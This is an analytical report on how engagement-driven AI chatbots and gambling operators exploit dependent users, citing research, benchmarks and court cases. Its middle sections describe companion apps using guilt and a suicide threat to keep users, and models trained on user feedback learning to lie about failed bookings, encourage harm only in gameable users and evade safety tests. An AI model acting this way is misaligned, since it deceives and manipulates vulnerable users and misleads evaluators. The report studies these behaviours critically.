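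HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company called a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it tried too hard to keep conversations going and flattered people extravagantly. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI had already named sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid, but it had no finished test for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company weighed HH's good numbers against the team's impression and released it on Friday 25 April.

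Users complained at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether to open a "soggy cereal cafe" and got the reply that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update.

OpenAI's engineers found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. The company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Users' approval had therefore counted both in training, where it helped to produce the flattery, and in the A/B test, which let the flattery through. Training was probably the stronger influence, since a test settles only one choice per release. But the test was the last numerical check, and it was biased towards the same fault it was supposed to catch.

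The A/B test correctly showed that its participants liked HH and returned more often. Some of those who objected after the release may have been unusual, because a product's loudest users are seldom typical. Flattery may also take longer than a short test to become tiresome or do damage. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, OpenAI could see that a visit was longer but not which of the user's two sides had led to it.

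Withdrawing HH didn't solve the problem either. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that chief executive Sam Altman also called too sycophantic. GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding, and the company didn't want to lose those gains. HH was public for about two days, so it cannot explain the conversations that drew people in for weeks. Allan Brooks's month of delusion, for example, came after the rollback. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are evidence of a problem, but they don't establish how many crises would have happened with a less flattering model.

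### A goal of 5% more daily users

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 flattered people less and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. In October Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all staff. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

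That same month, OpenAI published its estimate that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. The company was measuring attachment among its users while trying to get more people to come back daily. Nothing in the reporting suggests that it used the estimate to increase daily use, and it could have met that goal honestly, for instance by making ChatGPT better at spreadsheets.

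The bigger weakness of such a goal is that it cannot show what happens to attached users, who are about one user in 670 (0.15%). The number of daily users would hardly change if all of them doubled their visits, or if all of them recovered and left. A team working towards the 5% would have to check separately to learn how these users were doing.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the metric, telling The New York Times that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI's August 2025 announcement about break reminders had made the same point, adding that the company cared less about time spent than about whether people left having done what they came for. Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a similar line in its comparison to a trusted friend. Both companies distinguish between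 reasons for returning, but a return rate doesn't show why users come back.

Still, the reply is partly right. Someone who tries an assistant for a tax question and never opens it again was probably disappointed, and most return visits to most software are surely harmless. Return visits are also harder to fake than clicks. They work best as evidence when people can easily go elsewhere.

For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for emotional support, and had eight of them keep diaries for four weeks. Most had started with tasks such as planning or schoolwork and gradually moved on to personal matters. One said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening". Participants described real benefits, but also worried about dependency, one-sided validation and privacy. Many kept using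 chatbots despite these worries, because therapy cost too much or they didn't want to burden their friends. One participant wanted a person to talk to but didn't have one.

In the model above, these people have a low *W*, meaning that the alternative to another conversation is worth so little that even a mediocre conversation is better than none. They were neither simply satisfied nor obviously compulsive. A company's retention would rise if its users became lonelier, even if the product did not improve. The study recruited eighteen people because they already used chatbots this way, so it cannot show how common this is. Vecchione and colleagues also largely assume that companies optimise chatbots for engagement, which interviews with users could not establish. But the interviews do show why a return visit can be sensible for the person and still be poor evidence that the product is good.

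### Telling useful return from compulsive return

Some kinds of data could separate the two. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much they want to use a product and comparing the answer with how much they actually use it. In the example of the very moreish feed, a person wants five items and views nine. The difference of four equals *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so the company can work out that *p* is 0.8. The company shouldn't try to minimise this difference, because people who never open the app have no regretted use.

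Satisfaction surveys help if the company looks at how the answers change with the length of a visit. People report more benefit from the longest visits when lasting interest is stronger than moreishness, but the longest visits are the worst when moreishness is stronger. For chatbots, the timing of the question also matters. HH's users preferred its replies, and people often gave a thumbs up to conversations with Claude that had a potential for serious harm. Asking a week later whether the advice worked or the evening was well spent would probably be more informative than asking right after a flattering reply.

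Counting how many people use a product can show problems that measuring the length of their visits misses. If a change makes remaining users stay longer while others stop coming, it has probably increased the product's moreishness. In this respect, OpenAI's goal of more daily users is better than a goal of more hours, because it would at least take into account people who quit in disgust.

Interrupting people perhaps gives the best evidence of whether they want to stay. In the model, a break hardly affects someone who is still interested, but it gives someone who is merely hooked a chance to leave. If many users leave as soon as a break appears, they were probably staying against their own wishes. People who set limits for themselves are probably doing so too, so a rise in their number after a redesign would be a warning. A randomised trial of OpenAI's break reminders would also supply this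 evidence if the company recorded who left as soon as a reminder appeared.

The company would want to know whether the office worker keeps talking after the reminder at midnight, whether she has tried to stop, and whether she comes back with new questions or the same request for reassurance. To find out, it would have to keep records of her over weeks, in more detail than it needs to calculate a return rate. If the reminder works on her, the company also learns how many visits it loses by showing it.

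## Manipulation of dependent users, by design and by training

A chatbot may pressure people to stay because a designer built it to, or because training rewarded the model for whatever won users' approval. Designers were using such pressure on websites long before chatbots, through dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the provider by steering users into choices they would not otherwise make.

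### Dark patterns on ordinary websites

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how well these designs work by trying to sell people something they had not asked for. Participants resembled the American online population and spent ten minutes answering questions, many of them about privacy. The researchers then told all of them, on screen, that they had a heightened concern about privacy and had been signed up for a data protection plan with a free trial followed by a monthly fee. At the end, the researchers explained that the plan did not exist.

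Some participants could simply accept or decline. A mild dark pattern offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", and people who chose the latter had to state that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. An aggressive version added up to three screens of text with ten-second countdowns, then asked people whether they were sure. In a presentation with the same title as the paper, Strahilevitz (2022) reports these results:

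| Version | Accepted the plan | Quit the survey | Expressed anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | Not applicable | 5.7% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 11.1% | 12.8% |

Counting the people who quit as refusals lowers the aggressive version's acceptance rate to 37%. That version sold the most plans but also drove people away. The mild version more than doubled acceptance and caused no measurable backlash, which is why Strahilevitz considers mild dark patterns the most insidious.

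In a second experiment, with 3,777 people, price hardly mattered. About 20% accepted a plan at $8.99 a month and 17% at $38.99, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also asked some participants a confusing question with a double negative. A third of them accepted the plan through their answer, but only half of those realised it.

Less educated participants were more likely to give in to the mild version, even with income held constant. But later research suggests that these designs work on more than a vulnerable minority. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes an experiment in which more than 1,700 people signed up for a realistic but fake streaming service and made six choices about privacy. Nagging, hidden information and extra clicks led people at every level of education to give up more privacy. These tactics even worked on many participants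 whom the researchers had told to protect their privacy as much as possible.

The designs in these experiments did not adapt to what a visitor had said, but a chatbot can tailor its appeal to the person and the moment. If the office worker writes that she should go to bed, that message shows she is about to leave, and her earlier messages may have shown that she hates to disappoint people.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

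Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched real conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "gtg". At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a well-being app. The share rose above half in very long conversations, partly because the search covered the whole text and longer texts have more chances to contain a match. Still, a company gets this signal that a user is about to leave most often in its longest conversations.

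The researchers then had GPT-4o play a new user on six companion apps. After four exchanges, it said it was leaving, and two of the researchers classified the app's answer. They repeated this 200 times per app. The share of manipulative answers was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average was 37.4% for these five apps, or 31% including Flourish, which gave no manipulative answers.

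About a third of the manipulative answers suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which was the most common tactic. Other answers implied that the companion would suffer, demanded a response, or hinted at something interesting to come. About one in eight described the companion restraining the user, for instance by grabbing their arm.

The simulated user had no history with these apps, so they were not responding to dependence. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether developers wrote the tactics into the product or the models picked them up in training. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so a possessive reply could come from a user's script. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without such replies. It is a public benefit corporation with no premium add-ons, but one app is not enough evidence that the business model explains the difference.

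### Effects on engagement and on the company

Three online experiments, with more than 3,300 American adults in total, tested the effects of these replies. In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then had to choose a goodbye message. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the real apps. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

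| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

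The paper's most quoted result, that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages sent after the hook "Before you go". The average rose by 3.37 messages, more than 14 times the neutral figure of 0.23. Time spent rose by 82 seconds, about five times the neutral figure.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect on people who really want to leave. Participants said goodbye because the software told them to, so many had no pressing reason to go. People also tend to respond to an unfinished sentence, and everyone in a sample of those who wrote back after the hook expressed curiosity, with replies such as "Sure what is it?". If the office worker lost 82 seconds every night, that would be about eight hours a year, but the experiment doesn't show whether the hook would still work in its second week.

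People who felt curious or angry continued the conversation more, whereas enjoyment made no significant difference. Angry participants wrote more messages, often to tell the chatbot off, but did not stay significantly longer. De Freitas and colleagues also read a sample of about 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. One person told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". A company that measured only the number of messages would count all of these replies as engagement.

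A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hook after five minutes of conversation and after 15. It worked equally well in both cases, so it doesn't require much of a relationship.

The needy and coercive lines made people much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The hook had no significant effect on either, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. This resembles the result for websites, where the mild dark pattern increased sales without a backlash. A company that ran A/B tests on time spent and cancellations would probably drop the line about grabbing an arm and keep the hook.

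Users may have some defence against manipulation. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, reports that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to continue out of curiosity. In the streaming experiment, being on guard was often not enough, but those participants had a goal of protecting their privacy, not a warning about specific tricks. Teaching people to recognise specific tricks might therefore work better than telling them to be careful.

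### Leaving after months instead of minutes

These experiments tested the general public, not people who depend on a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) offers a theory of why dependent users might find it harder to leave. In this theory, leaving means giving up the comfort of an attachment figure, and when the companion expresses distress at a goodbye, it also means resisting the urge to look after someone who seems to need help. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on more attached users. Nobody has confirmed this, and experienced users could instead tire of the appeals and ignore them.

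Interviews give some idea of what leaving is like. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people about romantic relationships with AI companions that had begun when the participants were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Some used companion apps, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

One participant told his AI companion that he was tired of studying. It asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he began asking about its worries. Another woke up each morning to her companion repeatedly asking whether she really loved it. A third received notifications while visiting her boyfriend in another city, asking why she was with him. When a fourth tried to end the relationship, her companion threatened to kill itself. She said this made her afraid to try another AI relationship.

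A chatbot's encouragement to see other people could also draw the user back to the chatbot. One woman told her Replika companion that she wanted to go out and talk to people. It agreed that this might be good for her, then added, "But until then, you always have me". OpenAI's sample reply for emotional reliance has a similar weakness because it ends with a question, which may invite the user to keep talking. Whether such replies protect users may therefore depend on how they end.

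Chen and Hiniker call these tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns" and attribute them to companies' interest in keeping users. The interviews are better evidence that the tactics occur than that this interest causes them. The companion that threatened suicide was another user's creation, based on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from the role. The researchers also sought out people in romantic relationships with AI, so the interviews cannot show how common these experiences are. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, so leaving was possible, though one woman said her farewell conversation made her doubt her decision to delete the app.

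Participants felt closer to a companion when it remembered small details about them, and one said that hers became more endearing as it learned from her. The same memory makes a companion's appeals to stay more personal when a user says goodbye. A companion that remembers the office worker's fear of being a bad friend can give her a more persuasive reason to stay than one she has just started using.

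Knowing that a companion is a machine does not necessarily protect users from its guilt appeals. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some of the writers felt guilt, obligation or grief towards companions that they knew were artificial. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the study does not show how common these feelings are among teenagers. But it does suggest that guilt appeals would keep much of their force even if the companion carried a label saying "this is an AI".

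### Testing models for engagement hooks

Developers could test for these tactics before releasing a model. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests chat models for dark patterns using synthetic prompts. *Eudaimonia*, a 2026 benchmark by Huang, Zhu and colleagues, instead uses messages that real people sent to ChatGPT, along with rewritten versions of such messages. It checks models against nine requirements. One forbids engagement hooks, defined as tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Others forbid flattery, made-up personal experiences and offering the AI as a replacement for human relationships.

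The benchmark has 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks, each asking whether a model's answer breaks a particular requirement. A language model does the judging. Four models released in September 2026 had these failure rates across all the requirements:

| Model | Company | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | xAI | 13.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra | OpenAI | 19.2% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | Anthropic | 28.6% |
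| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Google | About 34% |

Companies can reduce these behaviours. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks 19 months before Grok-4.7 came out. Greater capability alone does not reduce them, since GPT-6-Astra and Claude-Opus-5.5 scored higher than Grok-4.7 on a general index of intelligence but failed more checks. Giving Claude-Opus-4.6 more time to reason also made almost no difference. Models did worse in longer conversations, where Grok-4.7 failed 20.1% of the checks and GPT-6-Astra failed 24.0%. Part of that increase comes from the scoring method, because one bad reply anywhere in a conversation was enough to fail a check.

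Huang and colleagues selected messages that had led at least one of three older models to break a requirement, so these scores don't estimate how often the models manipulate people in everyday use. The overall score is also a poor measure of hooks in particular. Across all 26 models in the study, the most common failures were offering to replace human relationships and failing to disclose being an AI, each at 63%. A model could improve its overall score by disclosing that it is an AI more often while using just as many hooks.

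The benchmark doesn't cover notifications or time limits, so a company could message the office worker at 10:50 p.m. without affecting its model's score. Averaging over many users' messages can also hide a model's manipulation of just a few users.

### Learning to target users through feedback

Training can produce exactly this kind of model, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training, and repeated four steps:

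1. Software presented the model with a situation, such as a user who was tempted to take drugs again and wanted to talk about it.
2. The model wrote a reply.
3. A second language model played the user and rated the reply, which gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down.
4. The researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then began again with the updated model.

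The model learned to manipulate users without being told to. In one set of conversations, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see what the tool had done, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted that encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

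At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate answers.

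A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose that 98 of 100 users are ordinary and give a thumbs up to 80% of honest replies and 10% of harmful ones. The two gameable users approve of 20% of honest replies and 90% of harmful ones. If every user receives one reply, the expected number of thumbs up is:

| The model's behaviour | From ordinary users | From gameable users | Total |
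|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 78.4 | 0.4 | 78.8 |
| Harmful with everyone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| Harmful only with gameable users | 78.4 | 1.8 | 80.2 |

A model trained on user feedback would earn far less reward by harming every user than by being honest, but it would earn more by harming only the users whose feedback can be gamed. If fewer users were gameable, this advantage would shrink but not reverse, as long as the model could tell those users from the rest.

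If the model sometimes targets the wrong person, its accuracy matters. Let the gain be the extra approval from treating a gameable user this way, and the loss be the approval forfeited when the user is really an ordinary one. Selective harm then pays if

share of targeted users who are gameable > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

In the example, the gain and the loss are both 0.7, so the strategy produces a net gain only if more than half of the targeted users are gameable. Suppose the model recognised gameable users as accurately as the imaginary attachment detector described earlier, which found 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. If 2% of users were gameable, 65% of those targeted would be gameable, enough for a net gain. If only 0.15% of users were gameable, the share would fall to 12%, too few for a net gain.

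This offers some protection against extreme behaviour, but much less against mild manipulation. A little flattery or one more question before bed may only slightly annoy an ordinary user. If the loss were 0.05 instead of 0.7, targeting would be worthwhile for the model as soon as 7% of the targets were gameable. A model could then come to treat many people as dependent even when the evidence was weak, because it would lose almost nothing when it was wrong.

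### Why tests and filters missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models for sycophancy and toxicity using standard tests. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. The tests did not contain the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour, so they measured only its behaviour towards other users.

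Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data only slightly reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The models' benchmark scores improved, however, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the models had become safer.

The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking task, though, the model switched from obvious lies about the error to deception that was harder to recognise. It discouraged users from travelling at all, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

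Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers had a therapy model write out its thoughts before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice, such as taking drugs, as good for the user. They attribute this "motivated reasoning" to training and caution that the written reasons may not be what produced the reply.

### From simulated users to real ones

The main weakness of this research is that all the users were simulated. The researchers decided which users would reward harmful replies and gave the model a background description of each one. Real people reveal themselves more slowly and less clearly. Training on real users would have been costly and, for conversations about drugs or violence, hard to justify ethically. The models were also small by current standards. The harmful behaviours also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to the largest,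 with 27 billion parameters, but this doesn't establish what happens in the much larger models companies now deploy.

Evidence from real products supports parts of the result. The HH update and the ratings of Claude conversations showed that real users sometimes approve of replies that may be bad for them, as the simulation assumed. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment from the same period, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. None of this shows a commercial chatbot singling out its dependent users. But such targeting would need only imperfect feedback and a model that can recognise who gives it, and the evidence makes those conditions look fairly ordinary.

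Training may also reward a system for changing its users. A recommender can get more clicks by finding what a person likes, or by shifting her tastes towards something that is easier to supply. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) describes a method that uses a model of how people's preferences develop to predict how a recommender would change them, before it is deployed. The method compares those changes with "safe shifts", such as the way preferences would have developed under random recommendations, and penalises the recommender if the two differ too much. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty caused shifts that were much closer to the safe ones.

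Something similar could happen with dependence. A chatbot trained on approval over one or two messages, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, can gain reward by exploiting users who are already dependent. One trained on return visits over months could also gain reward by making more users dependent. This remains a prediction, because when Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, training was too unstable to produce more harm than the shorter version. A developer could in principle use the 2022 method to penalise a chatbot for making people more dependent than they would otherwise have become. But preferences are not directly observable, so nobody can fully check the method's predictions, and someone would have to decide how much change is acceptable.

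### Manipulation without a stored score

The model in the simulation read a short description of the user and the latest message, and no database held a dependence score. Training linked some cues to harmful replies, and the model learned to target gameable users even when their descriptions did not say they were gullible.

A ban on storing dependence scores would therefore prevent only some kinds of exploitation. It could stop a company from looking up the office worker's score before setting her renewal price or scheduling a notification. But if she tells the assistant at eleven at night that nobody else understands her, a model trained on user approval may have learned to reply with something that keeps her talking. The model would infer her dependence while writing the reply, without storing a score. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

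Forbidding the model to make such inferences would be hard to enforce and would remove useful protection. An assistant has to recognise that someone has stopped seeing her friends before it can encourage her to call one. Developers have more control over what they reward. They could avoid training on users' approval or return visits in emotional conversations, or at least give those signals little weight, though the HH episode shows how easily a company can misjudge the weight.

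Testers could also check for targeting directly by sending a model the same request from two users who differ only in their signs of dependence. Williams and colleagues made this kind of comparison with two nearly identical user descriptions, and the model encouraged harmful behaviour for only one of them. A protective assistant should also respond differently to a dependent user, so a difference alone would not prove manipulation. The tester would have to judge whether the reply made it easier or harder for the user to leave. Outsiders could run such tests, but they would have to guess which cues matter. The company is best placed to find out, because it has the conversations it used to train the model.

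## What gambling shows about detecting harm and selling to the same customers

Online gambling companies have long had to choose, as AI companies now do, whether to use what they know about a customer to protect that person or to sell more to them. They record each customer's deposits and bets, and they earn most of their money from their heaviest users. In Britain, they must also look for signs of harm.

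Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers* describes research by David Forrest and Ian McHale of the University of Liverpool, who found that the top 1% of spenders supplied about 37% of online gambling revenue and the top 10% supplied 79%. Each of the top 1% staked more than £70,000 in a year, though they lost less than that because people bet their winnings again, and some of them were presumably rich. But heavy spending and harm overlap. In UK Parliament's *Time to act to reduce gambling related harm says Lords report*, a House of Lords committee said that 60% of the industry's profits came from the 5% who were problem gamblers or at risk.

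### How operators look for harm

An operator can look for harm in the business records it already keeps. Warning signs include growing deposits, chasing (betting more to win back losses), long sessions at night, and changes to account limits, as when a customer caps her deposits on Monday and raises the cap on Friday. Software can combine these signs into a score. British operators calculate such scores, and the government's *UK Gambling White Paper Book 2023* (2023) charts them against the size of players' bets.

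These records usually don't show what a customer can afford. Suppose an operator flags anyone who loses £5,000 in a month. It would miss a shop assistant who earns £2,000 and loses £1,800, but flag a surgeon who earns £20,000 and loses £6,000. To do better, the operator would need to know their incomes. The Gambling Commission, which regulates commercial gambling in Great Britain, asked for views on checking what customers can afford in 2020. Its *Changes to the licence conditions and codes of practice* (2020) reports that respondents suggested payslips, tax returns and access to bank records. Some also wanted an industry-wide risk register, since each operator sees only its own part of a person's gambling. Others objected that demanding financial documents might breach data protection principles.

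The accuracy of a harm score is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the people being harmed. As a substitute, a model can learn to predict self-exclusion, where customers ask an operator or a national scheme to block them from gambling. But respondents to the consultation cited research by the charity GambleAware in which most self-excluded people did not identify as problem gamblers, and some people exclude themselves only to avoid a particular product. Problem gamblers who never self-exclude would also count as healthy in the model's training data. A model could therefore predict self-exclusion very well and still miss many people who need help.

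The operator also has to decide what to do when its detector flags a customer. It could show her a summary of her losses, suggest a limit or stop sending her offers. To find out whether the summary helps, it would need a randomised trial, because a detector tends to flag people in unusually bad months, and their losses would often fall the next month anyway. The summary is also unlikely to achieve much if the marketing department sends her two bonus offers on the same day.

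### VIP schemes

Operators have also given customers special treatment because they gamble heavily. VIP schemes offer high spenders personalised bonuses, gifts and hospitality, often through a dedicated member of staff. Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers* reports Commission figures on nine cases. In the most extreme, VIPs were 2% of an operator's customers and made 83% of its deposits. Seven in ten enforcement cases against online operators involved VIPs or other very large spenders. The Commission estimated that some 3,760 of about 47,000 VIPs were likely to be problem gamblers.

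That is 8%, or 11 times the rate among the wider public by the Commission's figures. SBC News' *Winning post online VIP reliance exposed* (2020) objects that the estimate came from a small sample of VIPs who had taken a test, and that the public is the wrong comparison because VIPs are all gamblers. Among ordinary online customers, the rate was 3.7% for sports betting and 8.5% for casino games, so VIPs looked much like casino players. This weakens the claim that VIPs are unusually likely to have a problem, but it doesn't justify giving thousands of problem gamblers gifts to keep them playing.

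The same figures show that heavy spending is a poor way to detect problem gambling. If the Commission had treated every VIP as a problem gambler, it would have been correct for 8% of them and found only about 2.3% of all online problem gamblers, because most people with a gambling problem never spend enough to become VIPs.

The Gambling Commission recognised that VIPs were worth so much to operators that following the rules could conflict with short-term profit. Operators had repeatedly assumed, without checking, that big spenders could afford what they spent. Under rules set out in the Commission's *New rules to stamp out irresponsible ‘VIP customer’ practices* (2020), operators must now establish that a customer's spending is affordable and look for evidence of harm before making anyone a VIP. They must also verify the customer's identity, occupation and source of funds, and keep checking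 for harm afterwards. A named senior executive is personally accountable for the VIP scheme.

During the consultation, some respondents argued that a customer who failed the checks should keep VIP status because it came with closer monitoring. Some also thought customers would discuss their finances more readily with their account manager. Both arguments are plausible, since a good account manager may well be the first to notice trouble. But a VIP scheme exists to maintain or increase the customer's spending. Even the respondents who wanted account managers to carry out the checks agreed that someone else should decide who was eligible.

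The number of VIP customers had already fallen by 70% by September 2020, after the Commission challenged the industry in 2019 to improve. The government told the House of Lords that the tighter rules had reduced the number of schemes by 90% (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Operators can evidently cut back a profitable practice when a regulator threatens to ban it. But neither figure measures how much former VIPs went on losing. The rules also don't cover bonuses that operators offer to large numbers of customers, and the government told the Lords that free bets and free spins were still drawing addicts back.

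### RTM v Bonne Terre

One court case shows what can happen when an operator uses a customer's records for both marketing and protection. A former problem gambler, known in the English courts as RTM, sued Sky Betting and Gaming, the trading name of two companies, Bonne Terre and Hestview. His lawyer said he had lost more than £45,000 with Sky over almost ten years, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The case covers about two years from 2017. According to Bailiwick Express' *Alderney linked company used parasitic practices to exploit problem gambler*, he had by then run out of money, was paying off loans and put any winnings straight back into gambling, and he began to contemplate suicide.

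Sky kept around 500 data points on each customer and updated them in real time. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes models that predicted which customers who bet outside matches would also bet during them, and others that flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that Sky could improve its offers to them. In August 2018 alone, Sky selected RTM for 114 email campaigns. According to documents described in The Guardian, Sky had labelled him "high-value" and wanted to "win back" his custom when he stopped playing.

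Sky also had a system to stop marketing to customers at risk, but it never rated RTM's risk high enough to do so. Its financial triggers were too high for someone of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, Sky's witnesses accepted that some of the most attractive customers for marketing might also be those most at risk. Sky eventually suspended his account for safer-gambling reasons, in late 2018 or early 2019 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026). None of this proves that anyone set the triggers high to keep customers like him, and Sky says it has since made significant changes to its controls.

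The main legal issue was whether RTM had consented. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), he clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner in April 2017. Sky recorded a change to his marketing preferences that July and began sending him offers two days later. When Sky asked customers to renew their consent in April 2018, its records showed that he ticked four boxes and chose to continue with his existing preferences. RTM said he had not read the privacy policy and, if he did anything, would have ticked the boxes to make the request go away.

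Data protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In January 2025 the High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, held that RTM's consent did not meet this standard. She asked what he had understood and wanted, whether he had freely chosen to go ahead without understanding more, and what evidence Sky had of either. She thought Sky's 2018 process gave customers a clear choice, but found that RTM's gambling problem had impaired his ability to make one. On her reasoning, even a company with an excellent consent process could break the law if a customer had an addiction it could not detect.

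The Court of Appeal reversed this decision in April 2026. Lord Justice Warby, with whom the other two judges agreed, wrote that consent is an outward signal, judged objectively. A court must look at what the customer did, what the company told him and the general relationship between the company and its customers, but not at what was in his mind. Otherwise, he reasoned, no company could design a system that reliably complied. Alcohol sellers would face the same problem, as would any business whose customer clicked a button because of blackmail. The court also found the trial unfair to Sky, because the judge had decided the case on a theory that RTM had not argued and Sky had not had a proper chance to answer.

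Sky and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, had both suggested a compromise under which consent might be invalid if the company knew or ought to have known about the customer's condition. RTM did not adopt it, and the court rejected it. The compromise would have required courts to examine both the customer's state of mind and the company's, and a company might have had to prove that it did not know and had no reason to know.

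But the court said, without deciding the point, that a company's knowledge might matter in other ways. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose freely, his agreement might not count as unambiguous. Using his data might also be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something was overriding his will. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says these remarks may have made a different line of argument possible. Sky's lawyers had also accepted that if an operator had grounds to know that a customer was a problem gambler, it could not justify marketing to him by its own "legitimate interests", a separate legal basis for using data. The High Court had not decided whether Sky had such grounds.

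The Court of Appeal ruled that the case must go back to the High Court, which had not decided RTM's claims of unfairness. RTM also asked the Supreme Court to hear an appeal about the test for consent, which remains objective for now, and two points of procedure. The Supreme Court gave permission "in part" on 28 September 2026, but the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) does not specify which points it will hear.

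### When it pays not to know

If a company must act once it knows about a customer's problem, it may prefer not to find out. The government told the Lords in its 2023 statement that gambling companies already had to intervene "when they know that a customer is spending vast sums". A rule like that gives a company little reason to investigate a customer who is spending smaller sums he cannot afford.

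It can also be hard to prove that a company knew about a customer's gambling problem. Woods Whur's *Landmark High Court case rules against gambler seeking repayment of losses* describes an earlier case in which a man tried to recover his losses from the betting company Betfair. He had mentioned his problem to "an unnamed tall man" in Betfair's hospitality box at a stadium and to the landlord of his local pub. The judge concluded that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known about the problem, and that it would have owed him no duty even if it had known.

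An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. A problem gambler brings the operator £2,000 a year, and a successful claim by him would cost it £10,000. Checking him for signs of harm costs £20. If the operator never checks, it has a 5% chance of losing a claim. If it checks, finds the problem and markets to him anyway, the chance is 50%.

| What the operator does | Revenue | Expected damages | Cost of checking | Result |
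|---|---|---|---|---|
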